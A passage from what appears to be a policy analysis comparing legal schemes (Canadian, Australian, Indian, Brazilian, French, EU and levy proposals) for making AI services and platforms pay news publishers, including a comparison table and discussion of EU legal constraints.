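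Publishers also lost the readers that Facebook and Instagram had sent them. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in 2024 that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on the two services after a year of blocking. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, quotes an auditor's report in which some recipients also reported lower income, saying they "made more money before the removal of news on some social media platforms". Geist, a law professor who has long criticised the Act, thinks its failure was foreseeable. He also points out that the 2026 federal budget provides about C$1.5 billion of taxpayers' money for culture and news.

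The Act may not survive in its present form. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) cites one anonymous source for a rumoured agreement in which Meta would restore news and receive an exemption without paying for it. Meta would then seek AI licensing contracts with Canadian publishers it chose. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), the union's letter to the culture minister dated 2 December, objects to the reported exemption. The government was said to be close to granting it when trade talks with the United States collapsed in August.

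The Act is also poorly suited to generated answers. It applies when a platform reproduces any portion of a news article or helps people reach it, for instance through an index. A chatbot that says in its own words when a bridge will close, and gives no link, arguably does neither. MediaPolicy.ca reports that a parliamentary committee has asked the government to consider updating the Act for AI. It also expects that when Google's agreement expires in 2029, the company will argue that links matter less.

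### Proposals written for AI

India has the most developed proposal for a mandatory licence with a set tariff. In December 2025 a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published it as a working paper for consultation. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and authors and publishers could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of revenue once they sold a product. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and a single body would collect the money for rightholders. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented.

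Under this scheme, the Portuguese newspaper would not have to prove that a developer had copied the bridge article, and a developer could not avoid payment by dropping one newspaper. But the licence covers only training, and the answer about the ambulances came from retrieval. The newspaper might be paid for training on its archive and get nothing for the answer that replaced a visit. To cover such answers, legislators would have to extend the licence to retrieval, and a newspaper with a good paywall might then lose control over its most valuable articles.

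A levy on AI services would avoid the need to decide which uses require a license. In 2023, Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, proposed that providers of generative AI pay a levy because their output competes with human work. Collecting societies would spend the proceeds on authors. Many European countries already charge a similar levy on devices and storage media to compensate rightholders for private copying. A levy on chatbot revenue would apply equally to one-sentence answers and close retellings, with or without a link.

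Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would let rightholders prohibit the use of their works and require developers that use them for training or data mining to pay, with payment taking into account factors such as the developer's size. Developers would also have to disclose which protected works they had used. Because they would owe payment only for works they used, they could avoid paying for news by leaving it out.

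France's Senate took a more limited approach in April 2026, when it passed a bill on the burden of proof and sent it to the National Assembly. If evidence about an AI system's development or output makes it likely that the provider used a protected work, a court would presume that it did unless the provider proved otherwise. Only the Portuguese newspaper reported the twenty-minute detour, so an answer that mentioned it would be good evidence that the provider had used the newspaper's article.

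The presumption would help most when a service retells an article closely and denies having retrieved it, as Google did in the Like Company case. Publishers also need a developer's records to show that the developer must disclose them, and the presumption would reduce that problem. But it would establish only that the provider used the article. If the answer takes only facts from an open page, the provider can admit the use and still owe nothing under Szpunar's test.

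The European Parliament favoured keeping the permission requirement and making it easier to prove that a developer has used protected works. Its March 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI supported a rebuttable presumption of such use when developers do not meet their transparency duties. It also called for fair payment and for news publishers to have control over the use of their articles, and it rejected a global licence that would let developers train in return for a flat fee. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose any legislation.

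The table applies the schemes to the one-sentence answer about the bridge, with no link.

| Scheme | Must the publisher prove copying? | Can the service escape by dropping news? | Who sets the amount? | Who is paid for this answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian code | No, but the service must carry news | Yes | The parties, or arbitrators | Probably nobody |
| Australian charge | No | No | Parliament | Publishers with contracts, or the fund, if a search engine wrote it |
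| Canadian Act | No, but the service must carry news | Yes | The parties, or arbitrators; Google agreed a fixed sum | Nobody in particular, since Google's payment is fixed |
| Indian licence | No | Only by not training on protected works | A government-appointed committee | Rightholders, for training only |
| Levy on AI services | No | No | Legislators | Authors, through collecting societies |
| Brazilian bill | It must establish use, with help from disclosure | Yes | Negotiation under statutory criteria | Probably nobody, unless the model trained on the article |
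| French presumption | Only that use is likely | Yes | Contract or court | Nobody, if the answer takes only facts |

### Who pays, and who depends on whom

Unlike a right over facts, a levy that covers even one-sentence answers would leave everyone free to report the facts, although it does look like a tax on them. The cost would fall on AI companies and probably on their customers, including people who never ask about the news.

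A related complaint is that a levy is not tied to use. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that a platform owes the Australian charge even if it carries no news. According to Treasury Ministers, Mulino defended the government's narrower base in August as a way to target the part of the business that uses news, which is inconsistent with charging platforms that carry none. It would be more candid to call the charge a tax that funds journalism. Legislators could justify such a tax on AI services by pointing to the visits that publishers lose to generated answers, which Agarwal and Sen have measured for Google's summaries.

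CCIA also argues that the charge breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, because companies can reduce the charge only by spending money on Australian businesses. Meta made a similar complaint in June (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The EU would face the same objection, since most of the companies it would charge are American.

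Newspapers that get part of their income from Google may hesitate to investigate it or to support a competition case against it. The Canadian fund reduces this risk because Google does not choose the recipients, although publishers as a group still depend on Google to renew its funding in 2029. Australia's staff formula leaves newspapers less exposed to pressure from the companies, but it lets a minister change the weightings. A newspaper might worry more about the minister's influence than Google's, particularly if it reports on the minister.

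Large developers can absorb a fixed fee that would close a small one, so a badly designed scheme could protect large developers from competition. A share of revenue is less harmful but still a burden. At the Australian rate, an AI company with €20 million in revenue would owe €550,000. Australia's threshold would exempt that company, but it would then pay nothing for the answers it wrote from newspapers' articles. A mandatory licence could help small developers by giving them access to all publishers at once, whereas today OpenAI can afford contracts that they cannot.

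Publishers with valuable articles have the most to lose from a mandatory licence. News Corp, which can get up to $50 million a year from Meta, would have to accept the official rate. Under a levy, by contrast, publishers could keep their exclusive right and still sell licences, as Australian publishers can.

### Why Article 15 could not support such a scheme in the EU

A member state could not implement Article 15 through a compulsory payment, because the Meta judgment allows payment only in return for an authorisation that the publisher is free to refuse. This rules out charging companies that show no news, since they need no authorisation, and mandatory licences, since publishers could not refuse them.

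EU legislators could create a mandatory licence with a new directive, probably under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal market power they used in 2019. The directive would need a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. The licence would limit authors' copyright in the news articles it covers, so it would have to pass the three-step test that Szpunar applied to the text and data mining exception.

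A charge like Australia's is closer to a tax, and Article 114 does not cover taxes. An EU-wide version would probably need all 27 governments to agree. A single country could act sooner, since France, Italy and Spain already tax the revenue of large digital companies. But if that country passed the proceeds to publishers, the Commission would probably examine the payments as state aid. A presumption like the French one faces fewer of these obstacles, because it changes a rule of evidence and leaves the publisher's right to refuse intact.
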